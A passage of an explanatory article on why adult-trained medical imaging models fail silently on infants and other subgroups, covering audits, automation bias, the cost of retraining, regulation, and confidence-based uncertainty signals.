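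Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this result. As almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, a ReLU network's top probability approaches 1. The proof excludes regions where two classes' scores rise at identical rates, such as the flat stretch below 60, but Hein and colleagues consider such regions very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem because it preserves the ranking, so the newborn would still rank above almost every adult. A rule that rejects low-confidence outputs fails for the same reason.

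The theorem has limited bearing on medical images because it relies on making the input arbitrarily large, whereas pixel values have a fixed range and an infant's ultrasound is no brighter than an adult's. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. The 2026 paper *Exactness at Inference* describes the same mechanism, in which the outermost straight pieces of the network's function extend indefinitely because there are no data there to bend them, and distinguishes it from cases where the output drifts towards a constant.

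Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's internal constants largely determined the output. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network.

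Falling back on class frequencies is reassuring when the classes are about equally common, because the prediction is then close to a coin toss. But many diseases are rare. If 95% of the training X-rays show no pneumonia, a network that falls back on class frequencies will predict "no pneumonia" with 95% confidence.

Confidence scores are fairly good at picking out unfamiliar images in standard tests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, cite AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99. In their own experiments, overlap caused more of the failures than extrapolation did. Overlap means the network's last layer represents an unfamiliar image much as it does a training image.

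Overlap seems the more likely problem with infants. A network tends to keep the features that separate its training classes and discard the rest, so it may lose whatever distinguishes an infant from an adult. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it represented much like cats. A score based on distance from the training data separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger models and ensembles didn't remove the underlying problem, and a standard Bayesian network has a similar gap because its posterior doesn't depend on the new patient.

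Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier on skin lesions from several sources and tested it on lesions from a hospital that was not in the training data. Some of the new hospital's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data. The network represented them internally as very similar to benign lesions and labelled them benign with high confidence. The false alarms for cardiomegaly in healthy infants may arise in the same way, if the model represents a newborn's wide heart as similar to the enlarged hearts of adults.

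The evidence that AI outlines the heart less accurately in infants is stronger than the evidence that it gives no warning when it does. Fischer and Özkan Elsen report Dice scores of about 0.84 to 0.85 in infants and above 0.90 in every older age group, for three methods trained on adults. They conclude that common uncertainty methods stay overconfident on unfamiliar patients. However, their main measure checks whether uncertainty and error fall in the same places within an image. It cannot show whether overall uncertainty rises in infants, which a clinic would need for a warning.

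### Averages hide small groups

If the confidence score gives no warning, an audit might. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 10,000 patients, 2% of them children.

| | Patients | Error rate | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,800 | 5% | 490 |
| Children | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.9% | 590 |

The model is no better than a coin toss on children, but its overall error rate is less than one percentage point above the adult rate. A routine audit of 500 random cases would find about 30 errors, compared with 25 if the model were as accurate on children as on adults. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about five. The hospital would have to check roughly 4,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it checked only 20 children, it would find about ten errors, compared with one at the adult rate.

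Averages of predicted probabilities can mislead even more, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) gives this cancellation as one reason overall calibration checks miss poorly served patients. If a model overstates the risk by ten percentage points in half the patients and understates it by ten in the other half, the average error is zero.

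A hospital can easily check results for children separately if it records age and someone thinks to look, but some groups have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets within a class that can affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a good result on the common kinds can hide a poor one on a rare kind.

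A clear example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. A model for detecting it on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without one, whose untreated condition can be fatal. The overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

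Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up only 38 of 643 cases. Both examples show that an audit can miss a failing group. They don't show whether the individual errors were silent, because the researchers measured accuracy but not confidence.

Researchers tried to find such groups automatically by clustering images according to the network's internal representation. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, the same technique failed to separate the problem cases.

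Splitting the results by recorded traits may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have about patients. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography model was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race and density had no significant association with missed findings. This study also measured only errors, but it suggests that a hospital that compared patients by race alone could have overlooked the group at risk.

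### The right answer may never arrive

An audit needs correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. For a heart outline, an expert has to draw the correct answer, which is the work the model is meant to save. The correct diagnosis for a patient may not be known until months later, perhaps at another hospital.

The model's output can also affect which patients' true diagnoses the hospital learns. A false positive usually leads to more tests, which expose the error, but a false negative may lead to none. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, warn that a triage system would give lower priority to ill patients it labels healthy.

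Suppose 50 of 1,000 children have a serious disease and the model flags 25 of them, all of whom doctors then diagnose. Of the 25 it misses, five get worse and return to the same hospital, which diagnoses them too. The hospital's records now list 30 ill children, 25 of whom the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 83% when it is actually 50%. The more clinicians rely on the model's negative results, the higher its apparent sensitivity will be, because fewer of the children it misses will be diagnosed.

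The labels used to train and test a model can themselves be biased. In the chest X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists tend to miss a disease in some group of patients, a model trained on their reports can learn to miss it too. A test against the same kind of labels would then count the shared mistake as correct.

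### Plausible outputs invite trust

The clinician is the last safeguard. Anyone would notice a jagged outline far from the heart, but a smooth one in roughly the right place looks like a good measurement. Experiments show that even specialists often accept wrong advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

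In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a situation closer to subgroup failure. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a model that was systematically wrong about a certain kind of patient. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

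Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased models' predictions came with images highlighting the areas that had influenced them, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The clinicians evidently could not tell from these images that the models were using the wrong evidence.

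Neither experiment involved children, and both contained far more planted errors than a hospital would expect from a product it bought. Frequent errors might make readers more suspicious, so the studies could understate the danger of rare ones. Neither study tested how clinicians respond when the advice comes with a warning.

### The same pattern in other groups

Other patients are at risk too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays and measured how often each model labelled an ill patient "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, where patients aged 20 and under supplied 2.2% of the images, these errors were more common among them than among older patients. They were also more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The NIH collection was an exception, with the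 highest rates among men and patients over 80, but the estimate for the over-80s was based on only 37 images.

Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms, which means the models leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply being less accurate on them.

The same models' "no finding" outputs were more often right for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer of the younger patients were ill.

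| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients per 1,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Ill, labelled "no finding" | 120 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Healthy, labelled "no finding" | 320 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Share of "no finding" outputs that are wrong | 120/440 = 27% | 40/850 = 5% |

The model misses ill patients twice as often in the younger group. Yet a perfectly calibrated confidence score for "no finding" would be 95% for a young patient and only 73% for an older one, because illness is less common in the younger group. The higher score would make the missed young patients harder to notice.

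Later research has narrowed down the cause, at least for race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. No model had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital, so the models separated ill from healthy patients about equally well in each group. But at the threshold shared by all patients, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Groups with the fewest false alarms tended to have the most missed disease.

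This pattern would arise if a model consistently gave one group lower disease scores. Lotfinia and colleagues note earlier objections that differences in disease prevalence, label quality and other factors complicate such comparisons. They did not test a remedy.

Both studies measured error rates, not confidence. Lower scores could still raise the confidence reported for a missed diagnosis. If an ill patient's predicted probability of disease falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the output at a threshold of 0.5 is "healthy" either way, but confidence in that output rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

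*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) analyses predictions of hospital death made by APACHE IV, a scoring system for intensive care. The AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank patients by risk, was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. Anyone who compared only the AUROCs would have concluded that the system served African American patients better.

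*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of a skin cancer model that won a 2020 melanoma contest. The model's AUROC did not differ significantly between men and women in either of two age bands, but its predicted risks were wrong for at least one subgroup, and age was among the traits that best identified the patients affected. Most of the errors were overestimates, which are more likely to lead to needless biopsies than to missed cancers. The test provided little evidence about darker skin because, in the one dataset that recorded skin type, 22 of 603 images showed the fourth of six types and none showed the two darkest.

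Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested for silent failures most directly, in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*. They rotated chest X-rays slightly and divided them into four groups by how much a network's internal representation changed. The models missed the most disease in the group whose representation changed most, where sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than in more stable groups. Patients in that group averaged 54 years old, compared with 65 in the most stable group, and more of them were Black (20% against 14%) or Hispanic (9% against 4%).

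Mean confidence was nevertheless highest in the least stable group. For one model that detects fluid in the lungs, it was 0.92, compared with 0.77 in the most stable group. Much of that difference comes from healthy patients, whom the model classified with high confidence. Among patients who did have fluid in the lungs, mean confidence was the same, at 0.78, in both groups, even though the model was more likely to miss the fluid in the least stable group.

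## Why hospitals often cannot retrain the model

The most direct way to correct a model that fails on children is to train it on children. This has usually worked where researchers had enough images. In *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained networks to outline organs on CT scans from adults only, children only, or both. According to Laborie and colleagues, the adult network's Dice scores on children aged up to two ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, depending on the organ. The network trained on children scored 0.78 to 0.97 across all organs and age groups, and the network trained on both scored 0.79 to 0.97 and was no worse on adults. *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, a congress abstract apparently about the same work, mentions 1,000 adult and 400 children's scans.

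Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) tested TotalSegmentator, a public model that outlines organs on CT. Its mean Dice score was 0.81 on adults and 0.73 on children. They then fine-tuned an adult model on children's scans and trained a new model on children's scans alone. Both helped, with no significant difference between them. The score for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, rose by 79%.

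The table gives Dice scores from four other studies. The liver tumour result is from *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, for a network trained on CT scans of only 56 children. The others are from Laborie and colleagues' review.

| Task | Age of children | Adult model | After training on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-ray (Candemir, 2015) | under 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
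| Lungs on X-ray (Candemir, 2015) | 2 to 10 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Lungs on X-ray (Candemir, 2015) | 11 to 17 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Lungs on X-ray (Rajaraman, 2023) | under 2 | 0.64–0.88 | 0.93 |
| Brain regions on MRI (Bermudez, 2020) | 2 to 4 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Liver tumours on CT | about 2 on average | 0.55 | 0.86 |

The gains are largest in the youngest children and almost disappear in teenagers. Rajaraman and colleagues found no benefit from children's images above the age of two. Images from the youngest children are therefore the most useful, but they are also the scarcest. The liver tumour result probably overstates the effect of age, because hepatoblastoma is a cancer of early childhood and the adult model's training data may not have included any cases.

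Retraining doesn't always close the gap between a model's performance on children and on adults. AuntMinnie's *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* describes a review of six studies that fine-tuned adult models on limited children's data. Five studies found a significant improvement, but none of the fine-tuned models did better on children than the original had done on adults.

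### How many infants it takes

A hospital needs images to train the model and other images to check the result. Suppose it wants to know the retrained model's sensitivity, which is about 80%, to within 5 percentage points. If it tests n infants who have the disease, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05², or 246 infants. All of them must be ill, because sensitivity is measured only on ill infants. If 5% of scanned infants are ill, the hospital needs images of about 4,920 infants. With a margin of 10 points, it needs 62 ill infants.

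Few hospitals see that many. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a research programme, NeoCLIP, that gathered just over 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns in 16 years, or about 1,250 a year. At that rate, collecting 4,920 X-rays would take about four years, even if each came from a different infant. Searching old records for known cases is faster, but the records must contain enough of them. Many childhood diseases are uncommon, and AuntMinnieEurope notes that the images are scattered across institutions, age groups and imaging protocols.

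Little can be inferred about infants from results for ten-year-olds, so each age band needs its own test. Measuring sensitivity this precisely in four bands requires 984 ill children. Training is less demanding, since Kumar and colleagues' combined network worked at every age.

Differences between hospitals add to the problem. *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models* (Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian, 2024) compared three collections of children's X-rays with one of adults. By the paper's measure, a private collection covering ages 0 to 16 was more like the adult images than like a Vietnamese collection, mostly of children under two. An adult model fine-tuned on the private collection to detect pneumonia had an AUROC of 0.52 on the Vietnamese children, barely better than guessing. A model trained on children can evidently still fail on other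 children, so each hospital needs to test it on its own patients.

### The cost of expert labels

Retraining also requires someone to label the scans correctly. In the liver tumour study, three people outlined each tumour in the test scans. For the 359 children's CT scans that Chatterjee and colleagues used, trained analysts outlined the organs and a radiation oncologist reviewed the outlines.

Even simple labels take many hours to produce. If a radiologist needs two minutes to label a chest X-ray, 4,920 X-rays take 164 hours. With three readers per image, the work takes 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks. Outlining a dozen organs on a CT scan takes far longer. Cheng and colleagues point out that conventional retraining also has to be repeated with each distribution shift, such as when a clinic buys new imaging equipment.

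Radiotherapy is a partial exception because doctors already outline organs to plan treatment. Some of Kumar and colleagues' labels came from such plans. The availability of these outlines may be one reason why so much of the evidence for retraining concerns organ outlines. A hospital that wants to detect pneumonia in infants doesn't get labels this precise from routine care, although it can extract rougher ones from radiologists' reports.

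### Privacy, and training without pooling images

Hospitals could pool their images to reach the necessary numbers, but privacy rules make this difficult. idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a German university press release, says that records of newborns and children are subject to strict data protection rules and usually stay inside the hospital. Consent is not always an obstacle, since an ethics board waived written consent for a study at Cincinnati Children's that used existing CT scans to train an organ model, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2024).

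Federated training avoids moving the images. In the usual version, each hospital trains its own copy of a model, and a central server averages the copies. Rao and colleagues used a sequential variant in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They started with an adult model that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays, then sent it from hospital to hospital to train on each one's images. The study covered 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries and almost 3,000 X-rays.

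On newborns, the adult model had an average error of 4.30 centimetres, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI model adapts adult X-rays for neonates* that each hospital contributed only 50 X-rays to the training. Models fine-tuned at a single hospital had an average error of 1.29 centimetres, and the shared model was more accurate than these at 29 of the 30 sites.

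This is the best evidence that small hospitals can retrain a model together. The remaining error still matters because, as Yesil notes, a tube misplaced by one centimetre can cause a newborn's lung to collapse. The study used old images, so it doesn't show that the model prevents injuries. Finding the tip of a tube also suits this approach, since every X-ray of an intubated newborn contains an example. With a disease that affects one infant in 100, a batch of 50 X-rays would often contain no cases.

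### Forgetting

Training a model on new patients can make it less accurate on the kinds of patients it was first trained on. The model uses the same internal numbers for everyone. When developers fine-tune it on children alone, they adjust those numbers to reduce the error on children, and nothing in the training penalizes new errors on adults. Researchers call this drop in accuracy catastrophic forgetting.

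Fine-tuning a model on children can reduce its accuracy on adults only slightly. When Bermudez and colleagues fine-tuned their brain model on children, its Dice score on adults fell from 0.715 to 0.698. When they included adult scans in the new training data, the adult score fell only to 0.704, and the score on children was 0.89 instead of 0.90.

Fine-tuning a model on children can also severely reduce its accuracy on adults. In *PSAT*, Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an adult CT model on children's scans alone. Its Dice score on adults fell by 13 points out of 100 for the oesophagus, by 9 for the gallbladder, and from 81 to zero for the prostate. The prostate differs greatly in size between the two groups; the paper's examples measure 30 cubic centimetres in an adult and 3 in a two-year-old. Mixing adult and children's scans during fine-tuning kept the adult scores close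 to those of a model trained on both groups from the start.

Retraining on children's scans can make a model less accurate on adults, but a hospital can still retrain if it plans carefully. It can keep the original model for adults and use the new version only for children, though it then has to maintain and test two models. It can also train on adult and child scans together, but if the vendor doesn't share its adult scans, the hospital may have to take them from a public collection.

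### The vendor's model and the regulator

All of these methods require access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many commercial products give a hospital only the outputs. The hospital can test such a product, restrict its use or replace it, but only the vendor can retrain it.

*Trade‐off of different deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation approaches for treatment planning* reports a test of LimbusAI, a commercial program trained on adults, on CT scans of children due for radiotherapy to the brain and spine. Its mean Dice scores on two groups of children were 0.71 and 0.73. According to Laborie and colleagues, it often left out the lower oesophagus and cut off part of the kidneys. The researchers compared LimbusAI with models they trained in-house, not with an adapted version of the product. They still considered commercial tools useful for small organs in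 the head, which change less with age.

A vendor that agrees to retrain its product may need permission to sell the new version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI, it also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 FDA action plan, and the agency issued its current guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

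A hospital that altered a commercial model on its own would be using a version that the FDA had never reviewed. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues propose plans designed for children, under which a company could update its model step by step and commit to collecting more evidence after the device is on sale. Such plans suit updates within a device's existing purpose better than an extension from adults to infants, which may change that purpose.

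A hospital in the European Union that retrained a purchased adult model for infants would probably take on a manufacturer's legal obligations. The Medical Device Regulation applies these to anyone who changes a marketed device's intended purpose, or who modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. The regulation has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, but one condition is that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in, also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if its provider specified them at the first assessment.

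The need for clinical evidence may deter vendors from developing devices for children more than FDA review time does. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues found a median review time of 162 days for devices labelled for specific ages under 18, compared with 134 days for other devices, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Of the children's devices, 14% listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 2% of the others.

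### What device labels reveal about children

Buying a suitable product instead of retraining one is difficult because device labels often don't show which products are suitable. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues examined 952 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices as of November 2024.

| What the label states about age | Devices |
|---|---|
| No mention of age | 565 |
| Specific adult ages | 272 |
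| "All ages", or adults and children in general terms | 102 |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 |

The rows overlap because 35 devices were labelled for specific ages both above and below 18. Only five products were exclusively for children, and seven companies had extended an existing device's label to include children.

Even the word "pediatric" can mislead, because the FDA applies it to everyone under 22 when it regulates devices. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as pediatric and found that half were labelled for patients aged 18 and over.

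A label that includes children doesn't prove that anyone tested the device on them. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* describes a review of 876 AI devices, of which 149 were labelled for use in children. This count is higher than 42, presumably because it includes general labels such as "all ages". For 28 of the 149, the FDA documents included data from children. For 22, the manufacturer had validated the device only on adults. The documents for the other 99 lacked this information, so the number tested on children could be much higher than 28.

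Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* supports requiring manufacturers to disclose this information, but warns that if testing on children remains expensive and the market small, the cheapest way to comply is to print "not indicated for pediatric use" on the label. The article therefore recommends combining disclosure with financial incentives and simpler validation. Hospitals would at least learn from such a label that the model isn't indicated for children, but they still wouldn't have one that works on infants.

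### Cheaper remedies

The easiest adjustment is to set a new decision threshold, which leaves the model unchanged. Shin and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Laborie and colleagues, tested an adult chest X-ray tool on children. The tool reports a finding when its score reaches 15%. Across all children, its AUROC was between 0.973 and 0.996, depending on the finding, but it detected only half of pneumothorax cases in children aged two and under.

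The researchers then chose thresholds to suit children: 11% for pneumothorax (down from 15%), 14% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 6% for fluid around the lungs. Sensitivity for pneumothorax in the youngest group rose only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the tool must have given 40% of the young children with a collapsed lung a score below 11%. A much lower threshold would catch more of them but reduce specificity.

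The result doesn't rule out threshold changes. Shin and colleagues chose one threshold per finding for children of all ages, and a separate one for the youngest might work better. The estimate is also probably imprecise. Sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.6 could come from as few as ten patients, so the improvement may be only one child. A hospital needs labelled cases to choose a threshold, but far fewer than for retraining.

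Another way to save labels is to let a network learn from images without diagnoses. Cheng and colleagues started with a model trained on 731,075 X-rays from public adult datasets. They made two altered copies of each child's X-ray, for example by cropping, and trained the network to give the two copies similar embeddings (the lists of numbers by which it represents images). For each copy, training reduces

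−log [exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)],

where s is the similarity to its twin, s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to copies of other images, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the twin and 0.1 to two other copies gives a loss of 0.34. If the twin's similarity were also 0.1, the loss would be 1.10. No diagnosis appears in the formula. The network learns to ignore the alterations and to keep what distinguishes one child's image from another's.

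Cheng and colleagues also processed the images to bring out detail in the lungs and remove printed text. They then trained the classifier on labelled X-rays from their private collection and tested it on two collections not used in training. The AUROC was 0.70 on the Vietnamese children, compared with 0.52 for ordinary fine-tuning. On a collection from Guangzhou, it was 0.92, compared with 0.81.

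The method reduces the need for labelled images but doesn't remove it, because the private collection contained 5,641 of them. It may help a second hospital more than the first. With under a tenth of the labels from each new collection (fewer than 500 images), it matched the best result of ordinary fine-tuning on that collection. Without any of those labels, its AUROC was 0.70, which is too low for a clinic to rely on.

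Developers can also alter adult images to resemble children's. The software that Kirscher and colleagues used normally varies the size of training images, reducing the volume of organs by up to 29%. They raised this limit to 50% and trained a new model on adults alone. The table gives Dice scores on a public collection of CT scans from children aged 0 to 16.

| Structure | Adult scans | Adult scans, shrunk further | Adult and children's scans |
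|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Prostate | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Small intestine | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Duodenum | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Shrinking helped most with the bladder, without reducing accuracy on adults, but did little for the intestines. Halving a 30-cubic-centimetre prostate leaves 15 cubic centimetres, still five times the size of the two-year-old's in the paper's example. Shrinking an organ also doesn't change its shape or surroundings. The remedy takes almost no extra work for a developer who is already training a model, but a hospital that cannot train the model cannot use it.

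### When retraining is infeasible and when it is only costly

A hospital that uses a closed commercial product cannot retrain it, however many images the hospital has. In practice, a single hospital also cannot retrain a model for a rare disease. If it sees ten infants a year with the disease, collecting 246 cases takes almost 25 years, and by then both the scanners and the model will have changed. Sharing the work with other hospitals helps only if enough of them have cases and can use the same model.

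Retraining a model that outlines organs is usually feasible. Fifty-six scans were enough for a useful liver tumour model, and a hospital may not have to train anything, because some organ models are open source. These include the model from Cincinnati Children's and the one tested in *Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation*. The second model's developers combined 189 of their own paediatric scans with 189 public ones. A hospital that uses an existing model mainly has to check it on local patients and meet the legal requirements for using it.

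Chest X-rays of infants fall in between. A large children's hospital with its own engineers could retrain an open model, and a network of smaller hospitals could follow the newborn study's example. A general hospital that images a few dozen infants a year probably could not retrain a model alone. Until someone supplies a better one, the hospital has to either stop using the adult model on infants or find a way to tell which of the model's outputs are likely to be wrong.

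## Signals from the model's own confidence

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still compute a signal of how reliable each output is and send the most doubtful outputs to a clinician. The simplest signals come from the model's own probabilities. Some need only one run of the model, while others measure how much the probabilities change when the hospital runs the model again under slightly different conditions.

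| Signal | Runs per image | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, or entropy | 1 | The model's probabilities |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often 30 | A model trained with dropout, and a way to leave dropout on |
| Ensemble | One per model, often 5 | Several trained models |
| Altered copies of the image | One per copy, plus the original | A way to submit altered images and read the probabilities |

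Access to the model is usually a bigger obstacle than computing time. In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on 25,596 chest X-rays with one graphics processor. Thirty dropout runs per image took about 39 minutes for the whole set, or less than a tenth of a second per image. But if a product reports a diagnosis without probabilities, the hospital can use only cruder versions, such as counting how often the diagnosis changes.

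### Highest probability and entropy

The highest softmax probability costs nothing extra because the model has already calculated it. Predictive entropy extends the two-class formula given earlier to any number of classes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

With two classes, entropy adds nothing to the highest probability, because it falls steadily as that probability rises from 0.5 to 1 and so ranks patients in the same order. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95 nats, although the highest probability is 0.6 in both cases.

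The highest probability reduces a lot of information to one number. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examined a network whose last layer receives 768 numbers describing the image. For any given image, small changes to these numbers affect the highest probability in only one direction. Changes in the other 767 directions have almost no effect on confidence, and an infant's image might differ from an adult's mainly in those directions. Shin and Kim's remedy adds a measure of distance from the training images. They tested everyday pictures, not medical images.

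### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout, the hospital leaves it on and runs the model many times on the same image. Each run switches off different units and gives a slightly different probability. The hospital uses the average probability as the prediction, and either the variance across runs or the entropy of the average as the signal.

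Variance across runs can miss a confident error, because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when the raw scores shift. If a run shifts the gap between two raw scores by a small amount d, the probability p changes by about p(1 − p) × d. A shift of 0.4 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.10 but a probability of 0.97 by only about 0.01.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several separately trained models instead of random runs of one model. Suppose three models give an X-ray probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60 for pneumonia. The mean is 0.84, and its entropy is

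−0.84 log 0.84 − 0.16 log 0.16 = 0.44 nats.

The entropies of the three separate outputs are 0.135, 0.199 and 0.673, which average 0.34. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the mean output, 0.44, gives 0.10. This difference is called the mutual information, and it measures how much the models disagree. If all three models had given 0.84, both entropies would be 0.44 and the mutual information would be zero. The calculation therefore separates cases that are ambiguous for every model from cases where the models disagree.

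Disagreement between models reveals an error only if they make different errors, and models trained on the same adults may not. Suppose developers train three copies of the earlier small model, which learned from adults which heart rates are too fast, from different random starting points. All three learn that a higher rate is more likely to be too fast. At 160 beats a minute, a normal rate for a newborn, the gap between each copy's two raw scores might therefore be 5, 6 and 7. The copies then label the newborn's heart rate "too fast" with probabilities of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, and their disagreement is about 0.001 nats. For an adult at the boundary of 100 beats, gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a disagreement of 0.02 nats. A clinic that reviewed the cases with the most disagreement would check the borderline adult and accept the error on the newborn.

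Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, also warn that two predicted outlines can agree while sharing the same errors. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, cite earlier research that attributed poor calibration under distribution shift partly to a lack of diversity among an ensemble's members. They therefore combined programs that differ in both method and training data. This helps with infants only if at least one program handles them differently from the rest.

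### Altered copies of the image

In test-time augmentation, the hospital runs one model on several altered copies of an image, such as rotated or brightened ones, and measures how much the output varies. With a single mirrored copy, the signal can simply be the difference between the two predicted probabilities, |p(image) − p(mirror image)|. If the model's output is an outline, the software has to reverse each alteration before comparing the results.

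The method assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, so Mahbub and colleagues avoided it. A more serious limit is that altered copies can keep the feature that misleads the model. If an infant's heart is 0.55 times as wide as the chest, slightly rotating the image doesn't change that ratio, so a model that applies the adult cut-off could give the same wrong answer on every copy.

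Shu and colleagues measured changes in an image's embedding instead of changes in the diagnosis. They rotated each chest X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and passed the copies through RAD-DINO, a network that describes an X-ray with 768 numbers. Their score is

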